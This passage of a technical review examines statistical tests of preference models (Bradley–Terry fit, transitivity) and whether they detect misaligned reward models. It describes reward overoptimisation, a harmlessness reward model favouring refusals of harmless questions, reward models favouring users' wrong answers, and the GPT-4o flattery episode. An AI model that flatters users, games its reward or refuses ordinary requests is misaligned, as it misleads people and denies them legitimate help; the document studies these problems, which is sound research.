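They constructed a test that achieves this rate and proved that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Quadrupling either the number of items or the number of comparisons per pair halves the smallest detectable misfit. Extra items help because the number of pairs grows with the square of m, while the number of scores grows only linearly.

Their test needs at least two comparisons of the same pair, so it cannot use a dataset in which every pair appears only once. The test estimates the squared gap between a win probability and the model's prediction, which requires an estimate of the squared win probability. Two comparisons provide that estimate, because the chance that a given item wins both is the square of its win probability.

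The theory does not give a usable cut-off, so Makur and Singh suggest getting one by shuffling the data. Their method uses the fact that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the product of the win probabilities around any loop is the same in both directions (Kolmogorov's criterion). In the 70% cycle, the products are 0.7³ = 0.343 one way and 0.3³ = 0.027 the other. Each step of the shuffle replaces a loop in the data, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, with the reverse loop. Each item still has one win and one loss, so the fitted scores do not change. After many replacements, the data look like a sample from the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores. Repeating the procedure shows how large the test statistic gets by chance.

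A barely detectable misfit can still make a ranking depend on how it is computed. Makur and Singh constructed preferences for which the ranking by fitted scores, computed with a method based on Markov chains, disagrees with the ranking by average win rate, although the misfit is only of order 1/√m. For a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the smallest misfit a test can detect is of the same order.

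### Eight real datasets

The Elo system, devised for chess, applies the Bradley–Terry model one game at a time, changing a player's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted win probability. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the underlying model on records of chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, renju (a board game), StarCraft and Hearthstone, and on about 1.5 million comparisons among 129 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Because the Arena items are whole language models rather than single responses, the test bears more directly on leaderboards than on reward models.

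The test resembles RESET in that it adds terms to a fitted model. Tang and colleagues split each dataset at random and fitted scores sᵢ to one half. On the other half, they compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one whose log-odds for player i over player j are

θᵢ − θⱼ + α₁·sᵢ + α₂·sⱼ,

where the scores θ are fitted afresh. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the scores from the other half add no information, and α₁ and α₂ should be zero apart from chance. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two fits. They report a rejection in all eight datasets, with p = 0.001 for Chatbot Arena and p < 0.0001 for the others.

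However, the rejections in the six largest player pools are hard to interpret. The free scores θ can already absorb any multiple of sᵢ − sⱼ, so the only new information is the sum sᵢ + sⱼ. Before testing, Tang and colleagues swapped the order of the two players in about half of the games, chosen at random, to remove any advantage from moving first. A swap reverses the result but leaves the sum unchanged, so the sum should not predict the results whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. The very large test statistics may have another cause, such as a fitting procedure that stopped before it found the best scores for thousands of players.

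The evidence from Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone is better. The added scores did not lead to a rejection on these datasets, so Tang and colleagues tried different terms. They fitted two numbers, u and v, for each item on the first half of the data, then added the products uᵢ·vⱼ and uⱼ·vᵢ. The difference between these products can represent cycles, which a single set of scores cannot. These terms produced the reported rejections. Trying two sets of terms raises the chance of a false alarm, but doubling the Arena p-value to correct for this gives only 0.002.

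A further test included each item's running Elo score at the time of the game. It also rejected the Bradley–Terry model for Chatbot Arena (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Because running scores change over time, this rejection could mean that the items' strengths were not fixed, perhaps because the voters changed or began to ask different questions.

### Rejection without worse predictions

The part of the Arena misfit that the product terms measure is tiny. With the test's cut-offs, p = 0.001 corresponds to a total gain in log-likelihood of about 9 over roughly 750,000 comparisons. That is about 0.00001 per comparison, compared with 0.082 for the 70% cycle.

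Tang and colleagues also measured how well several systems predicted each game from the games before it. Elo uses one number per player, Elo2k uses several and can represent cycles, and the pairwise method estimates a separate win rate for every pair of players. The table shows the average log loss for four of the datasets. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.

| Dataset | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
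|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

In all eight datasets except Hearthstone, the best predictions came from Elo or one of two similar systems that also rank players on a single scale.

They explain this by dividing the loss into two parts. The first is the loss of the best fixed model of that type, which includes any misfit. The second is regret, the extra loss from learning the parameters as the games are played. For Elo, the average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T), with N players and T games, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. More flexible systems eventually fit better but have more parameters to learn. In simulations and on real data, they tended to predict better than Elo only when players had many games each, often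 more than a thousand. Chatbot Arena has about 23,000 comparisons per model, yet the flexible systems did no better there, because the best Elo2k model in hindsight was barely better than the best Bradley–Terry model.

A Bradley–Terry model can predict the pairs that people compare well and still rank the items incorrectly. Tang and colleagues constructed five players with a clear order, in which player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time. The only games were 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 3 against 5 and 4 against 5. Player 3 almost always beat the weak player 5 and ended with a score of 4.60, while player 2 faced harder opponents and scored 0.89. The fitted model therefore predicted that player 3 would beat player 2 about 98% of the time. With 10,000 simulated games, the confidence intervals for the two scores were far apart.

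No test of fit could have detected that this ranking is wrong. With five players in one connected group and only four pairs observed, the model has four free parameters for four win rates, so it reproduces them all exactly. Games between players 2 and 3 would have revealed the error. By contrast, a test that rejects the Arena model at p = 0.001 has found a real misfit, but one that hardly affects predictions.

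### Do language models have one ordering?

Transitivity tests check weaker assumptions than those of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates. The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong condition, which implies the weak one.

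The pooled preferences of the college-admissions chatbot's users satisfy weak transitivity but violate strong transitivity. Essay tips always beat interview tips, and interview tips beat grant information 80% of the time. Strong transitivity therefore requires essay tips to beat grant information every time, but they do so only 80% of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested strong transitivity in seven open-weight language models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks. In the two factual tasks, it chose the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, it chose the funnier of two jokes or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. The researchers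 repeated each comparison many times, using four prompt wordings, both orders of presentation and random letters as labels.

Their statistic is the average amount by which triples fall short of strong transitivity. Random variation produces some shortfall even when a single ordering lies behind the choices, so they needed to know how much to expect:

1. They computed each item's average win rate against all the others.
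2. They fitted a curve that gives the chance of winning as a function of the gap between two items' averages. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell.
3. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and measured the shortfall in each.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all model–task pairs. Mixing prompts or orders could create false violations, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. Every model showed a significant excess in every task and combination. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

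The median excess across the eight combinations was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The latter was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

The simulated datasets only approximate what a single ordering would produce. The method assumes that a gap in average win rates can substitute for a gap in scores, which works best when the scores are close together. The test also assumes that noise is independent across items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise, as when similar items rise and fall together, is hard to distinguish from several orderings.

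### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several orderings and that one of them determines each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with some probability of choosing at random, and tested it by predicting the results for whole pairs of items they had held out. In most cases the mixture did as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

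Several orderings in a set of answers do not necessarily reflect several sets of values. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about population, Denver ranks third among the 50 cities in one component and 41st in the largest, a difference that appears to come from confusion about Denver.

The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 model–task pairs, including OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fit put nearly all its weight on one ordering, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was 4.9, close to the limit of five. In simulations, the method recovered the true orderings less accurately when there were five than when there were four or fewer.

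No mixture of orderings can produce a cycle whose three win rates average more than two thirds, so looking for cycles that reliably exceed this limit would test the mixture explanation directly.

### When a language model supplies the labels

Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to choose the better response. A reward model trained on those choices is fitted as if they came from a single set of scores. If the judge switches between orderings, the reward model learns a compromise that depends on which pairs the judge saw and may match none of the orderings. If the judge is confused about particular items, as DeepSeek-R1 14B was about Denver, the reward model can learn that confusion as a preference.

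A model judge is easier to test than people because it can compare the same responses hundreds of times in any combination. Chawla and colleagues used about 250 hours of GPU time for all their final comparisons, and the transitivity calculations took about one hour on CPUs. A developer could run the same test on a sample of prompts, with several responses to each, before collecting the training labels.

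Ordinary accuracy figures do not replace this test. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on four public preference datasets, and the models chose the better response in 74% to 82% of test pairs. The test labels came from another reward model, which gives each response a single score, so they cannot contain a cycle. High agreement with them therefore does not show whether human preferences contain cycles.

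A judge may also be consistent because it leaves out a minority view. Chawla and colleagues found three components in the human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding people of high status over them. Gemma 4 31B's fitted ordering resembled only the largest component. A judge that always followed the majority view could pass every test of transitivity, while labels pooled from real people might not.

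### Evidence that preferences are transitive

An ordinary test may fail to reject transitivity only because there is too little data. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, so a rejection is evidence that it holds.

The test measures how much the data would have to change to allow a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. The easiest way to reach the edge of a cycle is to suppose that A and C are really tied. Twice the resulting loss in log-likelihood is

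2 × 100 × (0.6·log 1.2 + 0.4·log 0.8) = 4.03.

The cut-off at the 5% level is about 4.23, so the test does not reject. With 66 wins out of 110 in each pair, the statistic is 4.43 and the test rejects a cycle. For the 70% cycle, the statistic is zero because the data already form a cycle.

With more items, the test computes this statistic for every triple and both directions of the cycle, and uses the smallest value. Toyoda proved that the same cut-off works for any number of items in large samples. A single triple that could easily be a cycle prevents a rejection, so the test has little power to confirm transitivity among several responses that people like about equally.

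The method also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which few preference datasets have. Toyoda leaves uneven designs and a test for strong transitivity to future work. A rejection supports only the existence of a ranking, which is not enough for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. For example, the pooled preferences of the college-admissions chatbot's users satisfy weak transitivity, but no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce them.

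### Hidden context after 2023

Those users are an example of hidden context. As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. If the distribution is wide, people may be judging the response by different standards.

Later work has tried to recover the standards themselves. Chawla and colleagues list methods that infer types of annotator, learn variables for each user or fit mixtures of preferences. Their analysis of the Moral Machine data shows that pooled comparisons can sometimes reveal distinct groups of judgements without information about who made them.

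In other cases, pooling the data hides the groups completely. Suppose half of the raters rank X above Y above Z, and the other half rank them in reverse. Each item then wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. Equal Bradley–Terry scores fit these win rates perfectly, so neither a test of fit nor a test of transitivity on the pooled win rates can distinguish two opposed groups from raters with no preference.

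Recording more about each judgement solves this problem. Suppose the disagreement is weaker, with one group preferring X to Y 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the analyst knows which group each rater belongs to, about 22 comparisons of that pair, split equally between the groups, give 80% power to detect it. If the groups are unknown, raters can rank all three items at once. The two opposed groups always put Y in the middle, whereas people with no preference would do so a third of the time and would produce five such rankings in a row with a probability of 0.4%.

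## Whether these checks would flag a misaligned reward model

A reward model is misaligned if it gives high scores to responses that people would reject if they had enough time and information to judge them well. A test of fit can reveal this only when the cause of the misalignment also creates a mismatch between the model and the labels people actually gave, and some causes do not.

### Five causes

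Sometimes no single score can represent people's preferences. An example in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), with numbers added, has three responses. A beats each of the others 55% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's frequent wins over C raise B's score. The fitted model predicts that A beats B only 47% of the time. A test of whether the log-odds sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would detect this misfit with 80% power from about 100 comparisons of each pair. The test can't be run if each prompt has only two responses, because it needs a loop of at least three.

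Disagreement between annotators is harder to detect, because pooled labels from groups with opposite preferences can look like indifference. If the dataset records who gave each label, a predictive check on how much annotators differ can detect the disagreement.

Labels can also contain a systematic error. Raters in a hurry may favour long answers because they look thorough, or flattering ones because they are pleasant to read. If the reward model learns to predict these labels accurately, no test of fit will detect the error.

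A reward model may also have to score responses unlike any in its training data. Pukdee and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training recovers preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but their guarantee covers only the pairs that raters compare. A check on the original labels includes no data on the new responses, so it cannot detect errors in their scores.

Finally, even if the raters judge correctly, the network may learn a shortcut by relying on something that merely accompanies good responses in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches datasets for such patterns. In the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the method found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted which response was correct (odds ratio 161). A network could do well on these questions just by rewarding apologies. Held-out questions from the same source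 would contain the same pattern, so they would not reveal the shortcut. Detecting it requires questions to which an apology is the wrong answer.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a possible example of a reward model learning a shortcut. A reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to responses that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Another reward model, not used in the training, penalised the same responses. The two models did not conflict on a dataset of harmful prompts, because refusing was the right response there. The error could also be in the labels, since raters asked which of two responses is less harmful may well pick a refusal even when the question is about yogurt.

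### Why biased labels pass every test of fit

Let q(y) be the score that response y would deserve on reflection, and L(y) its length in hundreds of words. Suppose hurried raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but with the scores

s(y) = q(y) + 0.4·L(y).

A sufficiently flexible network learns s. If two responses are equally good and one is 300 words longer, the network scores the longer one 1.2 log-odds higher and predicts that raters will choose it 77% of the time. They do choose it that often, so the prediction is right.

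Because the reward class contains s, the null hypothesis of a specification test is true, and a test at the 5% level rejects it 5% of the time. A Hausman test compares estimates from two parts of the dataset, but the length weight is inflated equally in both. The true coefficients on RESET's added terms are zero, and labels simulated from the model look like the real ones. The bias does not lower the confidence parameter β, and no model could predict held-out labels more accurately.

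A more sophisticated test of the same labels would do no better. Suppose a second population does, on reflection, value each extra hundred words at 0.4. Their careful labels would have exactly the same distribution as the first population's hurried labels. Any procedure that uses only the labels must therefore flag the reward model equally often in both cases, although the model is misaligned for the first population and correct for the second.

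Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of s more precise. Asking several raters about each pair helps if their errors are unrelated, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often work under the same conditions. Their errors may then be correlated, and quality control based on agreement will not remove them.

### Comparing two sources of labels

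Information from outside the labels can break the tie. Suppose a developer estimates the weight on length from a large set of quick labels and gets 0.40, with a standard error of 0.03. Experts with plenty of time then label a separate, smaller sample, which gives a weight of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. The test statistic is

(0.40 − 0.10)² / (0.03² + 0.10²) = 0.09 / 0.0109 = 8.3.

If both sources had the same true weight, a value this large would occur about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004). The variances add because the two samples are independent, whereas Hausman's formula is for estimates from overlapping data.

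Nearly all the uncertainty in the difference comes from the expert labels. The standard error is 0.104, and unlimited quick labels would reduce it only to 0.100. Four times as many expert labels would reduce it to 0.058, and the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power would fall from 0.29 to 0.16.

The two groups should judge random samples from the same pool of responses. Otherwise length might be a better sign of thoroughness in one sample than in the other, and the weights would differ even if the raters had the same standards. Noise also affects the weights, because more consistent raters have larger weights on everything. In this example, that could explain the experts' smaller length weight only if they were less consistent than the quick raters. Comparing the ratio of two weights, such as length to accuracy, avoids this problem.

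A rejection shows that the sources disagree, but not which one is right. To conclude that the quick labels are biased, the developer has to assume that the experts' labels are closer to what people would want on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions like this one cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Experts may share the bias, for example because length impresses them too or because they learned their standards from the same kind of text. Suppose the right weight on length is zero, and the quick labels overstate it by 0.40 and the experts by 0.10. The test can still detect the difference, and a developer who switches to the experts' weight removes three quarters of the bias. If the experts also overstated it by 0.40, the test would have no power, so the possibility of a shared bias is a good reason to distrust a pass. It is not a reason to dismiss a rejection,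 because a shared bias cannot create a difference between the sources.

The most important property of the second source is that it makes different mistakes from the first, and expertise does not guarantee this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. An expert watching the same video might also be fooled, but a touch sensor would not be. For language models, questions with checkable answers can serve the same purpose as the sensor, at least for factual errors.

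### Why optimisation leaves the data behind

Developers use a reward model by optimising against it. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best solution to this problem:

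new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(r(y)/λ).

Suppose one response in 10,000 has an odd feature for which the reward model gives 5 extra points, and λ = 0.5. Optimisation multiplies the relative probability of such responses by exp(10), or about 22,000, so they make up 69% of the trained model's responses. But only about two of 10,000 held-out comparisons between the original model's responses would involve the feature. If the reward model got both wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.02 percentage points.

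Gao and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of optimisation. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and held out the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

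With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas described the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

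The labels in this experiment had none of the faults that tests of fit are meant to detect. The gold model always chose the response it scored higher, so a single score explained every label. There was only one rater, and its scores were correct by definition. The decline came from the proxies' errors, which grew as the responses moved away from the training data.

Proxy reward models with similar losses on the held-out labels tended to reach similar gold scores after best-of-1,000 sampling, although Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. Held-out loss may therefore help a developer choose between reward models, but finding where the gold score began to fall required gold scores for the optimised responses.

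*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) refines the curves with a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A developer could use such a law to forecast how much optimisation a reward model will tolerate, but only after measuring some of the model's results against a trusted standard.

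### Similar accuracy, different favourites

If reward models err in different ways on unfamiliar responses, disagreement between them could serve as a warning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch, differing only in random seed, and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. At the largest of three sizes, the 25 reward models agreed with held-out judgements of summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

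However, two reward models built on different copies ranked different responses highest out of 16 more than half the time. The response that one model ranked highest also got significantly lower scores from models built on other copies. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Held-out accuracy could not have predicted these differences, because it was nearly the same for all the models.

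Averaging the scores of five reward models, each built on a different copy, improved best-of-n sampling. An evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the original model 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% when a single reward model chose the summary.

But all members of the ensemble shared some errors. In the data on helpful answers, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, so raters showed no obvious preference for them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the responses were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, although the ones raters preferred had been only slightly longer. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

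Disagreement among the models did not reveal these changes because all the models extrapolated in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Evaluations by a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, also revealed less of the problem than evaluations by PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data.

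### When benchmark accuracy predicts results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how useful it will be. Most questions in the benchmark have one correct response and three wrong ones, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other tests, in areas such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

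The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. In experiments with 17 reward models, a very low score predicted poor results, but models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Other benchmarks showed the same contrast.

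Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning usually moves the language model much further from the original than best-of-16 sampling, whose KL divergence from the original is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. Properties other than accuracy also matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared accuracy on the language model's own responses, accuracy on responses from a dataset, and the variance of the scores. According to Malik and colleagues, it found that the variance affects the outcome too. A reward model can rank responses correctly but give them nearly equal scores, which leaves the language model little to learn from.

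These experiments measured results with other tests of skill. A language model can improve on such tests while becoming more flattering, so even a correlation of 0.87 doesn't show that a benchmark would detect that kind of misalignment.

### Biases in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, for particular biases. The tests mostly used questions with known answers, so they did not depend on another set of preference labels.

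To test for flattery, they kept only the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer. They added a wrong answer to the user's message, presented as the user's suggestion. The reward models now favoured the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions. The table shows this result beside the benchmark scores that Malik and colleagues report for three of the models.

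| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Favoured the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 31% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8 | 58% |

The model that led the benchmark was not the least biased of the three, and it still favoured the user's mistake on almost a third of the questions. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

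*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar problem in longer answers. For each prompt in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the responses with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school maths problems. They had a language model expand correct answers from about 171 words to about 477. An older reward model was more likely to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer had been expanded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

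All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. Ideally a reward model would score the high-confidence version highest on questions it gets right and the low-confidence version highest on the others. The correlation between the top-scoring confidence level and whether the model got the question right ranged from almost zero to 0.35.

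Calibration in the usual sense means that events with a predicted probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applies this idea to Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where the scores of the four responses imply a probability that each is correct. This can reveal overconfidence that accuracy does not measure. But a reward model that is well calibrated on a benchmark's responses can be badly calibrated on those that optimisation produces. A perfectly calibrated model will also favour longer responses if the labels do.

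Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. For length, they found a direction in the network's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones, and deleted it. When the reward models then chose among 64 responses to new prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. This is a good result for the repair, but it also shows that a real change in bias can leave benchmark accuracy almost unchanged. The method did not work for flattery, because deleting the tendency to agree with wrong users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

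All these tests started from a suspected bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find candidate biases by generating possible explanations for a reward model's choices and keeping those that hold up when the responses are edited. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six candidate biases in one reward model, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on data aimed at such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias. Such searches can find only patterns they can express. On one part of RewardBench 2, *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate patterns and found none significant, which could mean that there was no shortcut or that the search could not express the one that existed.

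### Checking that a repair worked

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, with a penalty for each token in a response. They tested three penalty sizes, including zero, with four random seeds each. As the penalty rose to its largest value, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But the model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them and considered the repair a success.

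They also proved that no score on a fixed set of audit responses can rule this out. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same repair and the same audit data, but different starting language models. After training, one case is a clean success. In another, the responses improve but acquire a new bias. In a third, they acquire the new bias without improving. In the last, the repair goes too far and makes the responses worse. Every score that depends only on the audit data is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit response.

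A second theorem shows that the auditor can tell the four cases apart by measuring the true reward and the other suspect features on the language model's own responses, with and without the repair. Developers lack the true reward, so in practice they need a substitute, such as the trivia questions. The theorem also covers only the features that the auditor measures.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported all the evidence needed to establish a clean success. They also retested one published correction for length. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter ones higher scores, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original. An earlier study of methods that train directly on preferences,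 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), also found that a length correction did not relieve overoptimisation and might make it worse.

### Repeating the checks during training

As training changes the language model, developers can keep testing the reward model by collecting new labels on the language model's latest responses. Suppose the reward model predicts that these responses beat the original model's 80% of the time, but raters prefer them in only 65% of 200 new comparisons. The gap is more than five standard errors, so the developer should stop and retrain the reward model. If the developer runs ten such checks at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when the reward model is right, so each check needs a stricter cut-off, such as 0.5%.

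The formula from Gao and colleagues predicts how much retraining should help. If k rounds of reinforcement learning each cover a distance of d/k, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d·(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term, the gain, grows slowly with the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

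Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled new responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained a small proxy reward model on the labels and optimised a language model against it. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive, and it was highest when they trained the proxy on the labels from every round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

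Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable method. When training instead continued from the latest version, the language model often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. If a check flags the problem late, developers may therefore have to discard the trained model as well as correct its reward.

New labels can reveal errors on unfamiliar responses and shortcuts that stop working there, but not a bias that the raters still have. This problem could not arise in Wolf and colleagues' simulation because the gold model was right by definition. With the hurried raters, the reward model would predict a 77% win rate for the padded response in every round, and every new batch of labels would confirm it. The developer therefore needs to have some of the new responses judged by the experts, or by whatever other standard the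 developer trusts.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew after users complained of flattery. The training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that such ratings can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, offline evaluations had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Their reactions were fresh evidence about the new model's own responses, but could share the bias of the ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report on the episode, says that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off". Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because the user tests were favourable.
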